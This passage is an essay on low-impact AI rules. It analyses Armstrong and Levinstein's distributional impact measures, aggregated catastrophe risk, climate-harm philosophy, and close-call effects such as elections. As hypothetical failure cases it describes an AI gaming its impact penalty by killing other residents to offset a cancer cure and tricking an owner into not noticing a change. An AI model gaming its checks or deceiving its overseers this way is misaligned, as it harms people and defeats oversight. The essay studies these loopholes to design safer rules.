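Suppose a city's owners ask an AI to cure cancer. About 10,000 residents die in an ordinary year, with a standard deviation of 100, and 2,000 of those deaths are from cancer. The cure cuts the total to 8,000, so the distance for yearly deaths is almost 1. If the cure is worth 1 point and the penalty weight is 0.5, curing cancer scores 0.5. If the AI also kills 2,000 other residents a year, the total returns to 10,000, the penalty disappears and the score rises to 1.

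An exact-state rule would require the same people to die on the same days as in the baseline, so the killings would not help the AI comply. The distributional rule is designed to ignore who dies, since otherwise it would forbid a cooling fan that changes whom a storm kills. The AI can therefore replace one set of victims with another. Counting expected deaths would not detect this, because the killings bring the expected number back to 10,000. Even checking each resident's risk can fail. If everyone has the same 0.2 per cent yearly risk of dying of cancer, the AI can replace it with an equal risk of being killed by the AI.

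Adding killings to the list would catch this plan but would not remove the incentive behind it. A cure also raises the population and lowers hospitals' incomes, and the AI gains by reversing those changes too. Similarly, an AI that has painted a car pink might trick the owner into not noticing, because an owner who notices will tell other people.

The designers could try to remove the incentive by updating the baseline at every step, so that the AI compares each new act with doing nothing from then on. After the cure, killing 2,000 people would count as 2,000 extra deaths. But some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an AI has built a nuclear power plant that will soon start up, but the AI has not yet added the safety features. Doing nothing from then on would lead to a radiation leak, so this baseline would penalize the AI for preventing the leak.

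Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is to exempt the AI's intended output. Suppose the AI's output is a message $O$, such as the recipe for a drug. They add a device that prints a random message if the AI never starts, so there is some tiny chance that the same recipe appears anyway. If $V$ stands for the values of all the outside variables, the rule now compares

$$P(V \mid X, O) \quad\text{with}\quad P(V \mid \neg X, O).$$

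Doctors receive the same recipe in both worlds, and about 8,000 people a year die in both. The rule therefore does not penalize the cure, and killing 2,000 people would raise the distance from 0 to almost 1.

However, the exemption covers everything the message causes. If the drug also sterilizes patients, it does so in both worlds, so the harm doesn't count as a difference under the rule. The arrangement, which Armstrong and Levinstein call an "unsafe output channel", blocks the AI's other routes of influence, but the message itself can still cause harm.

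They also suggest exempting a result instead of a message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. A random pick leads to this announcement one time in a thousand. The rule compares only worlds in which the owners make the announcement, so the AI may raise the chance of success as far as it can. In every other respect, the world should look as it would if the random device had happened to pick the best stock.

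This protects people only if the lucky choices are mostly safe. Suppose ten of a thousand candidate drugs cure cancer, and one of the ten also sterilizes patients. Patients are sterilized in 10 per cent of the worlds where a random choice is lucky. An AI that picks the harmful drug raises that share to 100 per cent, a distance of 0.9, while one that picks a safe drug lowers it to 0, a distance of 0.1. If five of the ten drugs caused sterility, both distances would be 0.5, and the rule would penalize a safe choice as heavily as a harmful one.

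### A one-in-a-thousand catastrophe

A rule that allows a total variation distance of up to 0.001 also allows an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. If AIs run a thousand such experiments and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

Total variation distance is the same for a 0.001 rise in the chance of extinction as for a 0.001 rise in the chance of a wet day. The remedy is to weight each change in probability by how much the outcome matters, as in the earlier proposals to count expected deaths from a poison and expected damage from an ocean collapse. Armstrong and Levinstein's collection of utility functions is a general way to do this. They suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a collection that probably includes whatever people value. If one function in it assigns a loss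 of 10,000 to extinction and 1 to a wet day, the same rise of 0.001 counts as 10 for extinction and 0.001 for rain.

Choosing the weights means deciding what matters, which is some of the work that low-impact AI was supposed to avoid. But a rough scale of harms is much easier to write than a full account of human values.

A limit on expected deaths is harder to check when the harm is a very rare catastrophe. If a rule allows each act 0.01 expected deaths, an act may raise the chance of killing all eight billion people by at most about one in a trillion. If testers run $N$ simulations and see no catastrophe, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about $3/N$, so they would need over two trillion runs to confirm that an act meets the limit. They could instead break the catastrophe into steps, such as the failure of each safeguard, and estimate the probability of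 each step. If four safeguards each fail one time in a thousand and their failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in a trillion. But if a single flood would disable all four, the probability that they fail together is at least the probability of the flood.

Climate economists have not solved this problem either. In *The focus on emissions*, the philosopher John Broome notes that climate change has a small chance of destroying civilization. Estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide leave out this chance because economics has no adequate way to value such a catastrophe.

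Some philosophers would leave it out on purpose. *Against Broome's “Against Denialism”* (Bakshi 2023) cites Monton's argument that it is irrational to take very small probabilities into account, because they lead to paradoxes. Suppose an act has a chance of $1/2$ of causing 2 deaths, $1/4$ of causing 4, $1/8$ of causing 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the total is infinite, and an AI could spend all its effort on ever less likely disasters. But only about eight billion people are alive, and if we cap the losses there, the total is about 34 expected deaths.

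A cap on losses repairs a rule better than a cutoff on probabilities does. A person who ignores one-in-a-thousand risks may never experience the disaster, but a rule applies to every act of every AI that follows it, so the ignored risks add up. The designers can also limit the total risk and divide it among the acts, because the chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If AIs may together add no more than 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, and they perform a million risky acts, each act may add at most one in a billion.

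### Many agents with imperceptible effects

Ordinary harms also add up, and philosophers have debated this using the example of one person driving for fun. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, argued that no storm or heatwave can be traced to a single drive, and that climate change would be just as bad without that drive. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, hold that nobody has a moral duty to give up reasonable emissions made only for enjoyment.

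Broome (2019) replied in *Against Denialism* that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. In the terms used for data centres, a car trip is both a nudge and a forcing. The nudge changes when and where storms form decades later, which changes who dies in them. Nobody can foresee who will be affected, and the changes are as likely to be good as bad. The carbon dioxide also warms the planet slightly, which raises the risk of harm a little. A distributional rule correctly ignores the changes to individual storms and counts the added risk, but the risk added by one trip is so small that any practical limit would allow it.

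An act that probably changes nothing can still have its full share of the expected effect. Suppose an airline adds a flight for every 100 extra passengers. A traveller who doesn't know how many others have booked has a 1 per cent chance of triggering another flight, so the expected increase in emissions is 1 per cent of a flight's emissions, or one passenger's share. If 100 AI travel agents each book one extra seat, each raises the chance of another flight by 0.01, which a limit of 0.02 allows, but together they make another flight certain.

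*Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) applies similar reasoning to gas molecules. If a large collection of them does harm, and there is a smallest size at which it does so, the molecule that brings the collection to that size makes the difference between harm and no harm. Philosophy Now's *Collective Action and Climate Change* describes a hypothetical drive that raises the chance of five droughts in a year from 0.01 per cent to 0.010001 per cent. This increase is too small to detect with an ensemble of practical size, but ten million such drives would raise the chance to about 10 per cent if their effects add up.

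In *The focus on emissions*, Broome estimates very roughly that a tonne of carbon dioxide shortens people's lives by about four hours in total. A typical European emits 560 tonnes in a lifetime, which comes to three months of lost life. *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome 2024) summarizes an earlier estimate for an average American, which ranges from half a year of lost life if the world responds to climate change moderately strongly to six or seven years if the response is very weak.

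The gas-fired power station in the data-centre example emits 3.5 million tonnes a year. If each tonne shortens human life by four hours, one year's emissions cause a total loss of about 1,600 years of life, but they shift the distribution of the Earth's temperature by a total variation distance of about 0.000006. A rule based on that distance would treat the data centre as almost harmless, so the rule also needs to count expected harm, even for a single AI.

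Bakshi objects that Broome's argument would also condemn unnecessary breaths, since a breath changes the weather too, as does staying at home. But the expected harm comes from adding carbon dioxide to the air, not from reshuffling storms, and a person's breath returns carbon that plants recently took from the air. Bakshi doesn't think Broome can use this reply, but an estimate based on the average effect of added carbon dioxide seems to allow it. Bakshi also points out that paying someone else to cut emissions doesn't bring back the storms that would have happened, but a distributional rule requires only that the odds be restored.

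His objection to the numbers is stronger. One of the standard economic models compares two futures that differ only by an extra billion tonnes of carbon, emitted as carbon dioxide, then divides the difference in harm by a billion. The result holds for a single tonne only if harm is proportional to emissions, at least on average. Testers who simulate a thousand data centres and divide by a thousand make the same assumption, which may fail near a threshold.

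Enforcing the rule after the fact would be difficult. In *Victims in Climate Litigation*, Mayer (2026) argues that emissions can worsen statistics such as death rates without making any individual a victim in the legal sense. An Australian court found that even a national government's contribution to the losses of Torres Strait Islanders was immeasurably small. One AI's emissions would be even harder to link to particular victims. Mayer recommends relying more on public law, which suits harms spread across a whole society. For AIs, that suggests limiting their total effect.

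To set such a limit, the designers can compare a world where all the AIs are running to one where none are. The distance between the two is at most the sum of the distances that the AIs add as they start up one after another. If the limit is 0.01 and there are a million AIs, each may add one hundred-millionth. Testers must measure each AI's share with the earlier ones already running, because if a power grid fails only when 100 AIs draw on it at once, each of them appears harmless when tested alone.

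The rule can also miss a large effect when two AIs have the same task and each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each AI then calculates that its own work makes almost no difference, however large the effect of the task. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact, and propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. Each of the two AIs must then compare its work with a world in which nobody does the task, so its calculation includes the task's effect.

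But indifference can also let a large combined effect through, and Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately in another example. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each assumes that the other is switched off. The laser would miss with only one coordinate, so each AI regards its own output as low impact, although the two outputs together save the planet. Two AIs that each made one harmless ingredient of a poison could pass the same test. Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch, and warn that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may be before the idea is safe.

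### Close calls

Armstrong and Levinstein would not count the breakfast that decided an election as high impact, and they have a reasonable case. Someone has to cook breakfast, and any cook might have served biscuits. It would also be strange to hold the AI to the baseline. Suppose that without the AI, the voter would have eaten apricots and then voted for Alice. An AI that foresaw this would have to serve apricots to someone who preferred biscuits, just to preserve Alice's victory.

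A counterargument is that an AI serving millions of people will affect many events that could go either way, and can determine the overall outcome if it favours the same side each time. Suppose a parliament has 101 seats, and each of two parties has an independent 0.5 chance of winning each seat. If the AI's choices raise one party's chance to 0.52 in every seat, a rule that allows changes of 0.02 permits all of them, but that party's chance of a majority rises from 0.5 to 0.66. The AI could do this unintentionally by serving the breakfasts people like best, if those happen to favour one party.

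Armstrong and Levinstein's permissive view still seems right for an AI that can't tell which breakfast helps which party. For an AI that can tell, the rule should cover the whole method of choosing breakfasts and count the majority as one of the outside variables. The method then has a distance of 0.16 and breaks the rule.

The designers could preserve an ordinary cook's freedom by using one as the baseline. Suppose human cooks would serve this voter biscuits 40 per cent of the time, and biscuits lead to a vote for Bob. An AI that had this information and served biscuits would raise Bob's chance from 40 to 100 per cent. If it instead served biscuits at random 40 per cent of the time, Bob's chance would be the same as with a human cook, but the voter would often get the less appetizing breakfast.

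A variation on the example is harder to repair. The AI can cook a better breakfast than anyone else can. The voter will choose Meg after eating it and Norman after a normal breakfast. No human cook could have swung the vote to Meg this way, so a normal breakfast seems safer. But the same reasoning would stop an AI from doing any job much better than a person could whenever it foresaw that the improvement would change an important outcome.
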